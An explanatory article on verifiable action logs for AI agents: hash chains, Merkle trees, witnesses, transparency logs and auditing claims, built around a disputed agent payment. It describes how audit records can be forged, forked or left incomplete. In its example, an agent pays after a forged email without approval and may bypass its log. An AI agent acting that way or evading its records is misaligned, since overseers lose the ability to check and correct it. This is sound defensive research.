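# Open standards for verifiable AI action logs: openness, privacy and adversarial scrutiny

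## What is a verifiable AI action log, and which parts of it can be open?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as by querying databases, sending messages, changing files or paying bills. An action log is a time-ordered record of what the agent did, usually kept by the agent's operator, the organisation that runs it. The log is verifiable if someone who distrusts the operator can test whether anyone has altered it since the events took place. Tamper-evident records are older than AI agents and use standard cryptography. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that the change is in the agents, which now take consequential and disputable actions of a kind that previously only people and cloud services took.

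Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent run by a software company pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent pays $48,000 into an account that nobody at the manufacturer recognises. The finance director denies having approved the payment, but the software company finds a row marked "approved" in its database. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, a law-firm article on payments by agents, discusses who can show what the company approved in a similar case, where someone altered a purchasing agent's instructions before the money went out. Early in such a dispute, the same facts could mean that the agent misread honest instructions, that a criminal took control of it, or that a criminal's own agent posed as the real one.

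The bank will probably not bear the loss. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that an unauthorised order generally still binds the customer if the bank followed in good faith a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed. The dispute is then between the manufacturer and the software company, and no statute settles it. The outcome depends on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

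Here the record is a row in a database that the software company controls. An administrator could have typed "approved" on Tuesday, after the complaint came in, and the row would look the same. This is a problem even for an honest software company, because it cannot prove that its record is accurate. The manufacturer may have negotiated a contractual right to see the log, but because the log can be edited, the manufacturer would only get a copy of what it contains today.

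### What an action log contains

Operators already collect a great deal of telemetry, the running output that developers read when software goes wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the typical entry as free or loosely structured text that code emits at its author's discretion, with no guarantee of completeness or integrity. The paper calls for audit records built as evidence for someone else's decision, with the same fields in every record and each decision documented in full in one place. Bindschaedler and his co-authors say the difference lies in who reads the records. Tools for monitoring agents assume that one cooperative party both produces and consumes the telemetry. That assumption is reasonable for debugging but useless when that party has a motive to alter the record.

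Their own design gives each action eight fields, and the invoice shows what each is for:

- The *intent* field holds the action that the model proposed, here a payment of $48,000 to a given account.
- *Policy evaluation* lists the automatic rules that examined the proposal, their verdicts and the version of the rules in force.
- *Human approval* identifies the approver, the time and the prompt that the approver saw.
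- *Execution* holds the exact command that went to the payment system, which may differ from the proposal.
- *Effects* holds the bank's reply.
- *Context provenance* lists the documents that the agent had read, so that an investigator could find a forged email among them.
- *Code provenance* fixes the versions of the agent and its tools.
- *Delegation provenance* names any other agent that asked for the payment, and the authority it passed on.

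Other proposals differ in what they record. The minimum record in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) includes sequence numbers and links to the operating system's own traces. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links a tool call to a step in the agent's plan and to a capability token, which is a digital permit for particular operations. An investigator could then check which calls used a given token after the plan had changed.

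A log can show whether an agent followed a rule only if its format records the relevant facts. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, consider machine-checkable rules such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Checking a log against such a rule can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log lacks the information to decide. If the format has no field for approvals, every check of a rule about approvals ends in the third result, however many events the operator records. The format's designers therefore decide in advance which violations anyone can later prove. *Agent Operating Systems* notes that a full replay of a model's probabilistic reasoning may be impractical, so rerunning the agent may not fill the gap. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite an industry survey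 in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools do most of the work in the rest of the subject.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from data. The same input always gives the same hash. SHA-256, one of the formulas in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), produces a 32-byte hash whether the input is one line or a million. NIST calls these formulas secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. Any change to a message will, with very high probability, change its hash.

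Suppose the software company hashes its payment record on Monday evening and sends the 32-byte hash to the manufacturer, which cannot read the record from it. When the dispute begins, the company produces the record, the manufacturer hashes it, and a match shows that the record has not changed since Monday. Cryptographers call a hash used this way a commitment. It works only if the operator sends the hash to someone else before the dispute, because an operator who can edit the record can also recompute the hash.

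Hashing records raises two practical problems. If a record holds little more than an amount and a yes or no, an outsider can work out its contents by hashing every likely combination until one matches, so designers add a secret random value before hashing. Both sides must also hash exactly the same bytes. Two programs may store the same invoice with its fields in a different order and get unrelated hashes, so Bindschaedler and his co-authors encode every event under strict rules for ordering fields and writing numbers.

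To create a digital signature, the signer computes a value from the record and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key, which the signer hands out, can check that value. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this assures the reader that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that a recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, which is called non-repudiation. Quantum computers may one day break current signatures, which is a concern for records that must last for decades. The US government approved two replacement standards in August 2024.

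What a signature proves depends on who signs. If the finance director had signed each approval with a key that only she held, the software company could not have invented one. If the company signs its own log, the signature ties the company to that version, but the company can sign a different version later. Surapani and colleagues note that a signature proves that the holder of a key signed, but not that a human intended the particular result, and they argue that no further cryptography can prove this intent. For example, the finance director may have signed "settle this month's invoices" and left a language model to decide what that included.

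Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of logs in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit the log unnoticed. The second level is an append-only log, from which entries cannot be removed. The third is a log in which each record contains the hash of the one before it, and the fourth is a signed log. Only two of the earlier approaches they survey offer any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Delay does not explain why so few do. They report that Aegis, a program that inspects tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-linked records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model commonly takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but does not prescribe cryptographic protection.

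### Five things that "open" can mean

A company that calls its log open may mean any of five things, and each can be open while the others stay closed.

The *record format* is open when anyone may read and implement the layout of a record without permission. If an operator published only the layout, outsiders would know that every record has an approval field, but they could not see or test any of the records.

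The *verification method* specifies which bytes to hash, whose key to use, and which earlier value the result must match. It can be public even if the format is secret, because hashing works on any string of bytes. A court's expert could confirm that a sealed file is the one the operator committed to in March without understanding any of its fields.

The *software* that writes and checks records can be closed even when the method is public, so two competitors can sell closed checking programs built on the same method. Sceptics can also write their own checker, and they need to be able to, because one supplied by the operator might report success whatever the records contain. Bindschaedler and his co-authors have published their prototype's code, about 1,500 lines of Python, but publication alone does not establish that an operator ran that code unmodified.

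The *records themselves* can be public while everything else is private. An operator could post its whole log online in readable form without hashes or signatures, and the public could read it but not verify it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, by contrast, the operator encrypts each event's contents, and a verifier can still confirm that the event belongs to the committed log without seeing those contents.

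The last part that can be open is the *process* that controls the standard. Anyone may implement NIST's hash standard, and NIST took two rounds of public comment before deciding in 2023 to revise it, but NIST made the decision itself. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a cardholder authorised an agent to buy, which Mastercard developed with Google. Mastercard published the specification and a first version of the software and invited developers and merchants to contribute. Transaction details stay closed by default, and the parties share only what a fraud check or dispute requires. An invitation to contribute doesn't guarantee a vote on what goes in, so merchants who rely on the specification have reason to ask who can change it.

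Of the five, the manufacturer in the invoice dispute needs only the method, a checker that its opponent did not write, enough of the format to interpret an approval, and the few records that concern its own payment. It does not need the records of the software company's other customers.

### Who checks, and what they might misuse

The people with reasons to check a log want different things from it, and each could also turn access to other ends.

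| Verifier | What they want to establish | What they might misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | That the agent kept to its instructions | Gaps in the record, to escape a purchase they merely regret |
| Opposing litigant | That the record is original and supports, or undermines, the other side's account | Prices, designs or client names that have no bearing on the claim |
| Regulator | That the operator obeyed the law across many cases | Data collected for supervision, which it may reuse for other purposes or lose to a thief |
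| Rival state | That the other side respects an agreed limit | Evidence of capabilities, targets and weaknesses |
| Security researcher | That nobody can forge or evade the log | A working evasion, which they may publish or sell before the operator repairs it |

US credit-card rules already let consumers dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* warns that a shopper who merely dislikes an agent's choice has an incentive to describe the purchase in those terms, and the merchant usually bears the loss. The roles also overlap, since an opposing litigant is often a competitor and a thief can pose as a researcher.

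### What operators and users want to protect

Surapani and colleagues observe that a complete log may contain the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning, retrieved personal data and details of access tokens, which makes the log a valuable target for attackers.

Some of this information belongs to people who never dealt with the operator. An agent that reads a mailbox copies correspondents' *personal data* into the log. *Trade secrets* enter through instructions and tool results. The manufacturer's log, for example, would show what it pays each supplier. *Credentials* enter through tool inputs, and a thief who finds a live password or token in a log can use it at once. *Security arrangements* are harder to spot and remove. A patient reader could use a long series of rule verdicts to work out which payments go through without human review, then keep a fraudulent payment just under the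 threshold.

Designers disagree about whether to log model reasoning. Bindschaedler and his co-authors leave it out because it varies between model versions, raises privacy and intellectual property questions, and may be covered by a provider's contractual ban on logging. Without it, the log would show that an agent made a payment after reading a forged email, but an investigator would have to infer why the agent treated the email as genuine.

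Encrypting a log's contents may not be enough to protect *military and police methods*. *Agent Flight Recorder* keeps the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity in plain text beside each encrypted event. Knowing that a police agent had queried a particular register on a particular night might tell a suspect all they need.

The finance director's case depends on a named person's approval, the company's internal controls and the documents the agent read. These are also the parts that someone will want to withhold, so deleting the sensitive fields would remove the evidence she needs.

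### Authorised parties, or anyone

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes a principle of auditability, which requires that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both while it runs and afterwards. Restricting access in this way fits the table above, in which every verifier could do some harm. The principle leaves open who authorises these parties. The manufacturer can expect a hearing if a court or regulator decides, but if the software company decides, the manufacturer needs its opponent's permission to check the log.

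Bindschaedler and his co-authors start from the opposite demand. Their design lets anyone who holds a disclosed record and its proof check it without trusting the operator or agreeing beforehand on a neutral third party. They have disputes between organisations in mind, but the argument is even stronger for people with no contract at all, such as a supplier whose money went to the wrong account, because nobody can list in advance everyone an agent may harm. They acknowledge that somebody must first hand over the record, the proof and, where the contents matter, the decryption key, but the cryptography doesn't compel anyone to do so.

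The two positions conflict less than they first appear to, because an operator could restrict who reads a record while still letting anyone test it. The question is how far the method of checking an AI action log can be made public, so that opponents, regulators and courts can use it, while the log's contents stay protected.

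## How can an outsider check a log without trusting the party that kept it?

Suppose that the software company's purchasing agent took eight actions on the Monday of the disputed payment, and that its recorder wrote one record for each:

1. The agent opened an email containing an invoice for $48,000.
2. It looked up the supplier in the manufacturer's accounts.
3. It asked the finance director to approve the payment and got no reply.
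4. It replaced the supplier's bank details with those in the email.
5. It ordered the payment.
6. It received the bank's confirmation.
7. It sent the supplier a payment notice.
8. It marked the invoice as paid.

On Tuesday, after the manufacturer complains, an administrator changes the reply in record 3 to "approved". The manufacturer's expert then receives eight records and has to find out whether they match Monday's records.

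### Linking the records

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the record before it. Each hash covers the whole record, including the earlier hash, so the hash of record 8, the last of the day, depends on all eight records.

The expert hashes record 1 and finds the same value stored in record 2. The hash of record 2 also matches the value stored in record 3, because the administrator changed only the reply in record 3. But the hash of the altered record 3 does not match the value stored in record 4, so the expert knows that someone changed record 3 or the hash in record 4. If only the reply in record 3 has changed, the expert may be able to recover the original by replacing "approved" with likely replies until the hashes match.

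A more careful administrator would also store the new hash in record 4. That changes record 4's hash, which then no longer matches the value in record 5, so the administrator has to continue the repair through record 8, whose hash is not stored in any later record. The administrator has then rewritten six records, and the chain is valid again.

### Proving a single record

Checking a chain also takes a lot of data. To connect record 3 to the end of the chain, the expert needs every record after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events. The paper's prototype did it with 3 kilobytes by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree.

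To build the tree, the recorder hashes each of the eight records, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains:

```
                     root
                /            \
           H1-4                H5-8
          /    \              /    \
       H1-2    H3-4        H5-6    H7-8
       /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
      h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
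```

Suppose the expert already has Monday's root and wants to test record 3. The operator sends the record and three hashes: h4, H1-2 and H5-8. The expert hashes the record to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get H3-4, combines that with H1-2 to get H1-4, and combines H1-4 with H5-8. If the result equals the root, record 3 was in the log on Monday. The expert has not seen any of the other seven records.

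Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

The software company can also use the tree to prove that it has only added records to the log. Say it gave out H1-4 at noon, when the log had four records, and the full root in the evening. To prove that the evening log extends the noon log, it supplies one more hash, H5-8. The expert combines this with the noon value and should get the evening root. Logs of other sizes can require a few more hashes. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, and later specifications call it a consistency proof. The administrator who changed record 3 on Tuesday cannot produce a proof that connects Monday's root to the new log.

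### What the operator can still do

All of this assumes that the expert got Monday's root from somewhere other than Tuesday's log. If the operator supplies the records and the root together, it can rewrite the history and recompute every hash. It can delete the final records, 5 to 8, and present a valid log of four actions in which the agent never paid anybody. Or it can show two parties different versions, one in which the director approved and one in which she did not reply, each of which passes every internal check. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or a fork.

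An outsider must still trust the operator of a signed log if the operator holds the signing key. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system that seals records of agent runs, acknowledges that whoever keeps the key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

Earlier work on protected logs mostly assumed an honest operator whose machine an intruder might take over. In the late 1990s Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gave each entry its own secret key, derived by hashing the previous key. The machine destroys each key after use, so an intruder finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash to compute earlier ones. The intruder can still delete earlier entries, but a trusted machine elsewhere that knows the starting key will notice the loss at the next contact. The scheme does not protect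 entries written after the intrusion.

That design depends on the machine destroying its old keys. A dishonest software company could keep the first key and rewrite everything. Crosby and Wallach therefore treated the log's keeper as untrusted and relied on auditors, who collect the roots it publishes and demand proof that the roots agree with each other. At least one auditor has to be honest, and the auditors together have to examine every root, because the keeper can tamper without risk if it knows that nobody will audit a particular one.

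### Depositing the root outside

The operator therefore has to give up control of the root before it has any reason to change the log. Most simply, the software company could email the root to the manufacturer every evening. That would be enough for the two of them, but the bank would have to trust the manufacturer about which root it had received. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that a forger would have to alter several logs with different owners.

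A timestamp authority is an outside service that signs a hash together with the current time. The verifier has to trust the authority's clock and its honesty. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses the risk that such a service colludes with a customer to backdate a document. In one of its two solutions, each certificate includes data from the previous certificate, and each customer learns who came next. A sceptic can then ask the next customer for their certificate, then the customer after that, and so on. The service could cheat only by preparing a false chain longer than the sceptic is willing to check.

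Their other solution needs no central service. The document's hash determines which people must sign it, so a forger cannot choose them. If half of all potential signers are corrupt and the scheme requires 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about a trillion variants of a document before finding one whose signers would all cooperate. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the linked version commercially since 1995 and publishes its current hash in the *New York Times*. A verifier can read the hash in a library copy of the newspaper without having to trust Surety.

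A timestamp alone does not stop an operator from preparing two histories. On Monday evening the software company could get valid timestamps for two logs, one with an approval and one without, then decide on Tuesday which to present. Preventing this requires a witness, an outside party that remembers the last root it accepted and demands a consistency proof before it accepts another. The *tlog cosignature* specification defines the witness's signature as a statement that it has made this check, and verifiers can require signatures from several witnesses.

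*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) describes how an operator could keep its log private and send witnesses only a signed root and the number of records. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and not a standard. Under the draft, an operator that publishes roots must declare a maximum interval between them, so a missing root is noticeable. The interval also limits backdating. With hourly roots, the operator has about an hour, plus the witness's response time, to invent a record and pass it off as older. Records added since the last witnessed root have no outside protection, and the draft counts a witness run by the operator only as "a replica".

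A witness can vouch only for the version of the log it saw. If the manufacturer and the bank rely on entirely different witnesses, the software company can show each group a different version, and neither group will notice. Verifiers who may end up on opposite sides of a dispute therefore need at least one honest witness in common. A witness also can't help if the company loses or withholds record 3, because the witness never held a copy.

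A transparency log is an append-only log that an outside organisation runs for many submitters. It issues proofs of inclusion, and auditors can read the whole log to look for inconsistencies. The best-known examples hold website certificates, and the IETF's *RFC 9162* describes an experimental protocol for these logs. A verifier must still trust the organisation that runs the log, but needs to trust it less if independent witnesses also sign the log's roots.

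The operator can instead write its root to a public ledger such as Ethereum, a blockchain that many independent computers maintain. The verifier then relies on the ledger to stay available and on its participants not to reverse old entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose Agent Flight Recorder uses a public ledger, compare five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Whom or what the verifier trusts | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Cost per event |
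|---|---|---|---|
| No outside deposit | The operator | Not applicable | None |
| Signed digest | The holder of the signing key | Whose key counts | Negligible |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log | Low |
| Timestamp authority | The authority | Which authority | Low |
| Public ledger | The ledger's continued operation | Nothing | Medium |

They conclude that a public ledger is worth using when strangers may end up in a dispute, and that a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be the better choice for two companies that can agree on an auditor. They built and measured only the ledger version, so their comparison with the alternatives is argued rather than tested. The comparison also leaves out witnesses, which would reduce the trust that a transparency log requires.

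"Nothing" in the last row is also slightly overstated. A verifier has to know which ledger address belongs to the operator, because an operator with two addresses could deposit a different history under each. Bindschaedler and colleagues have each operator publish its address separately, for example in a signed notice. If two conflicting deposits come from that address, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The manufacturer would need a copy of the notice from before the dispute.

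### RFC 9943, step by step

Outsiders can check receipts from any transparency log only if submitters and services use common message formats. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines an architecture for this. It is an IETF Proposed Standard, which means it has passed public review and has the organisation's consensus. Its examples concern the software supply chain, such as statements about who built or tested a program. The architecture would apply to the purchasing agent as follows.

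1. *Signed statement.* The software company writes a statement, for example "the root of Monday's log is this value", and signs it. A header identifies the company and the subject, which lets a verifier find other statements about the same log. If the contents are too large or too sensitive to send, the company can make the statement about their hash.
2. *Registration policy.* The company submits the statement to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature against the identities that it accepts, checks the header, and applies any further rules it has set. It must record those rules in its own log, so that an auditor can later repeat the checks under the rules in force at the time.
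3. *Receipt.* The service adds the statement to its log and only then issues a receipt, which is a signed proof of inclusion. The sample receipt in the standard comes from a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, as the proof for record 3 did.
4. *Verification.* The company attaches the receipt to the statement and gives both to the expert, who checks the service's signature and recomputes the path to the root. This works offline, but the expert must already have the service's public key and a reason to trust it.

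The threat model allows for any party to be dishonest. The software company may register a false statement, since the service checks who signed it and not whether it is true. The company may also register some statements and hold back others, so Birkholz and colleagues advise verifiers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. A dishonest auditor can do little harm, because as long as the company and the service protect their keys, nobody can falsely claim that they signed or registered a statement.

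The service itself could issue receipts for conflicting histories. The standard requires a service's log to be append-only and not to fork, but it lets the implementer choose how to ensure this, for example with special hardware or agreement among several machines. Two contradictory receipts would prove the service's misconduct to anyone who saw both. An operator can also register the same statement with several services, so that no single one has to be honest. The standard does not cover the legal or commercial consequences for a service that cheats.

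Two provisions affect how receipts can be used as evidence. The service need not log entries in the order the company signed them unless its policy promises to. Without that promise, a receipt for record 3 that predates one for record 5 does not show that the agent asked before it paid. Also, a service whose signing key has been stolen may roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. An honest company whose statement was logged after that point would have to register it again and would lose its original date.

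### Measurements from the Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a hash chain, Merkle trees and deposits on a public ledger in one recorder and measured what each part contributes. Every event record contains the hash of its predecessor. After a set number of events, usually 100 in their tests, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over the batch and hashes the tree's root together with the result for the previous batch:

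R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here M<sub>t</sub> is the root of batch t, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Only R<sub>t</sub> and a pointer to the previous deposit go on the ledger. Deleting a whole batch would leave the next one pointing to a value that nobody can produce. The operator keeps the encrypted contents elsewhere and can disclose the keys one event at a time.

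The main tests used artificial logs of up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds, and the researchers repeated the timing measurements 30 times on a single computer. The complete recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper describes the 48 microseconds as added time, but ordinary logging without any protection took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch and signing the deposit. These delays would not noticeably slow an agent, but the same speed would let a forger reseal a private log of a million events within minutes.

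The researchers also replayed five runs of SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, and found a similar pattern of overhead. These runs contained only 38 events in total, fewer than one normal batch, and none was an approval or a delegation from one agent to another. So the evidence from real agents is thin, and it doesn't include the kind of record the finance director's case depends on.

Depositing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, a cheaper ledger that settles its accounts on Ethereum in bulk, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computing work of 100 deposits on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices. The 3,000-fold difference comes entirely from the assumed prices, so actual costs could be very different.

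Smaller batches cost more but leave less of the log unprotected. At one event per second, a batch of 100 closes in under two minutes. A batch of ten closes in ten seconds and costs about $23 per 100,000 events. The purchasing agent, at eight actions a day, would not fill a batch of 100 until the 13th working day, so the administrator could change Monday's record on Tuesday, before any root reached the ledger. An agent like this needs deposits on a schedule, such as the declared interval in Mih's draft, regardless of the number of events.

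### What tests with injected tampering can show

To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight of them spread through the log and two at its very end. They repeated this for four kinds of tampering, adding one layer of protection at a time:

| Tampering | No hashes | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With deposits on a ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
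| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier never raised a false alarm. The 90% detection rate means that the chain missed a change at one position out of ten, the final event, because no later event could expose it. That rate does not estimate how often a chain would fail in practice. If one event in that log were chosen at random and changed, the chain would miss the change once in 10,000 attempts.

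The tree detected changes to the final event because the recorder had already stored that event's hash when it closed the batch. This result assumes that the tamperer edits the record but not the stored hashes. The software company controls both, so its position is closer to the last row of the table, which covers forks. A fork is a complete alternative history with valid hashes throughout. The chain and the tree detected none of the ten forks, but comparison with the roots on the ledger detected all of them.

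Tests like these are good at finding programming errors. A correct verifier should score 100%, so a lower score would indicate a fault, such as two programs encoding the same record differently. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's evaluation, NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. The evaluation also found six defects in the system and its test material, one of which forced the withdrawal of a measurement.

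The scores are much weaker evidence about a determined opponent, because in both projects the designers chose attacks that their defences address. They did not measure how often a thief would obtain the signing key, whether an operator could delay its deposits without anyone objecting, or whether actions could bypass the recorder. No independent verifier had yet tried NovaFabric's procedure for outside checks.

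Detection in the experiments was also automatic, because the researchers ran the verifier every time. In the invoice dispute, someone has to fetch Monday's root, request the proof and do the comparison, and nobody at the manufacturer had a reason to do that until the money went missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators could deposit money on the ledger for anyone who proved tampering to claim, but they have not built this.

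## What can a log that passes every check still leave out?

Suppose the software company had sent the root of Monday's log to an outside witness that evening, and the manufacturer's expert finds every hash and signature in order. The expert can conclude that nobody has changed the log since Monday evening. Now suppose the recorder never wrote record 4, which would have shown the agent replacing the supplier's bank details with those in the email. The log would hold seven records, each linked correctly to the one before, and the witness would hold a valid root for them. The expert would read that the agent opened an invoice, asked for approval and paid, and no calculation would reveal the missing step.

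A log is complete if the recorder wrote a record for every action in scope. Hashes can't ensure this, because an action without a record leaves nothing to hash. They protect only the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the records since the recorder wrote them. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their Agent Flight Recorder, which protects the events that reach it but cannot guarantee that all of them do. For example, a developer may connect a new tool and forget to log it. An operator could also bypass the recorder deliberately by giving the agent a second bank login.

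Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source recorder for agents, recommends a witness that stores the number of records and the latest hash. This exposes the deletion of records the witness has already counted, but not a payment that was never logged, because the witness counts only what the operator reports.

### False entries, stolen keys and the operator's clock

A log can pass every check even if an entry was false when it was written. If the software company's recorder had written "approved" into record 3 on Monday as soon as the agent asked for approval, without waiting for an answer, every later check would still succeed, because the signature would be valid even though the entry was false.

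Someone who steals a company's signing key can forge log entries in its name. Companies usually respond by revoking the key, but verifiers must then decide which of its signatures still count. The thief can put any date inside an entry, so *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes using the time at which an outside transparency log accepted the entry, which the thief cannot choose. Verifiers reject anything the log accepted on or after the revocation date. Forgeries accepted between the theft and that date still pass. If the company moves the revocation date back to the time of the theft, verifiers will also reject the honest entries from that period.

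The operator also sets the clock, so it can backdate entries between one outside deposit and the next. With a single deposit each evening, the company could write an approval at 6 p.m., date it 10 a.m. and place it ahead of the payment in the log. *Agent Audit Trail*, an Internet-Draft (Sharif, 2026), forbids backdating, but the basic check only confirms that the times never run backwards, so the backdated approval would pass.

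### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, ask what it would take to check a company's statement about its agent, such as "a person approves every external email". They adapt the method of assurance engagements, in which a practitioner tests a statement against criteria set in advance. Before anyone reads a record, the claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. There are three possible verdicts:

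- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy.
- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the records cover every action in scope, and each of those actions complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Their main argument is about a log that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) keeps about itself. Suppose the log shows two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval, which the team left out of the log. The auditor reads the same log in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so an auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

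A log of any length can pass every check and still leave out a violation if the audited party could have committed it without changing any record outside its control. Signatures, hash chains and deposits of the root hash with outside parties do not reveal the omission, because they cover only the entries that the party submitted, and those entries are the same whether or not the violation happened.

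Proving one violation is much easier than proving there were none. If reliable records show that an email was sent, and a complete list of approvals contains none for it, then the claim that every email was approved is false, whatever else the log leaves out.

The proofs assume that the audited party may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. They also assume that independent writers, such as a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter those records.

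### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. They first narrow the firm's statement to something testable. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by an authorization server. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand, and it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

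- *State A.* The auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address. This shows what the agent could do and not what it did in March, so the claim is undecidable.
- *State B.* For one email, all three records agree. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and hash. This email complied, but the auditor would have to match every other delivery before calling the claim supported.
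- *State C.* On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. Its chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the authorization server has no grant for the email. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim.
- *State D.* The agent's entry for another email names no grant, and the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable.
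- *State E.* The agent's signed and chained log passes every check and shows three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

In State C the confirmation comes from the agent's own interface, so the only evidence that somebody approved is the audited party's claim. The "approved" in the invoice dispute has the same weakness. An authorization server outside the software company's control would have given the finance director a record of what she did or did not approve.

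The verdict in State C also depends on which hour of data the server lost. If that hour came before the press email, it could have contained the missing grant, and the email would be undecidable too.

Comparing States C and E shows that, under these rules, a firm can do better by hiding a violation than by logging it. The auditor can attribute the press email to the agent because the agent's own log records it. If the team had left that entry out, the gateway would have shown an email from a shared account, and the verdict would have been "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would remove much of this advantage. They leave open whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation.

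### Does the argument hold?

The proof is valid, but it assumes that a violation could have happened without leaving an outside trace. From there, it follows quickly that the remaining records cannot exclude one. The proof therefore applies only where that assumption is true. For example, if the bank accepted only payment orders that carried a receipt from an outside log, the software company could not make an unrecorded payment through that bank, and the proof would not apply to such payments.

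"Supported" also requires certainty. Courts and auditors usually accept less, and a civil court may require only that a claim be more likely true than not. A log that an operator deposited every hour, and that includes the agent's embarrassing mistakes, may persuade a judge that nothing important is missing. Such a log still has value as evidence, but it cannot prove compliance by itself. A vendor implies that it can when it offers a signed log as proof that every payment had approval.

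The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is unrealistic. Dropping it strengthens the negative result, because a clean log can then be false in more ways. But dropping it also weakens the case for "contradicted" when that verdict relies on the party's own log as an admission. For example, a firm might log an email as the agent's to protect an employee who sent it.

A more serious difficulty is that the records may not be independent. In the example, the firm's identity team exports the server's log and its IT department exports the gateway's. That may satisfy an internal auditor who suspects the team running the agent. But if a customer sues the firm, the firm controls all three records, and the same argument applies to the firm as a whole. The customer needs at least one record from outside the firm.

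Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method on real or artificial records. They cite a preprint as evidence that a chain can miss false records.

### The test with 28 false records

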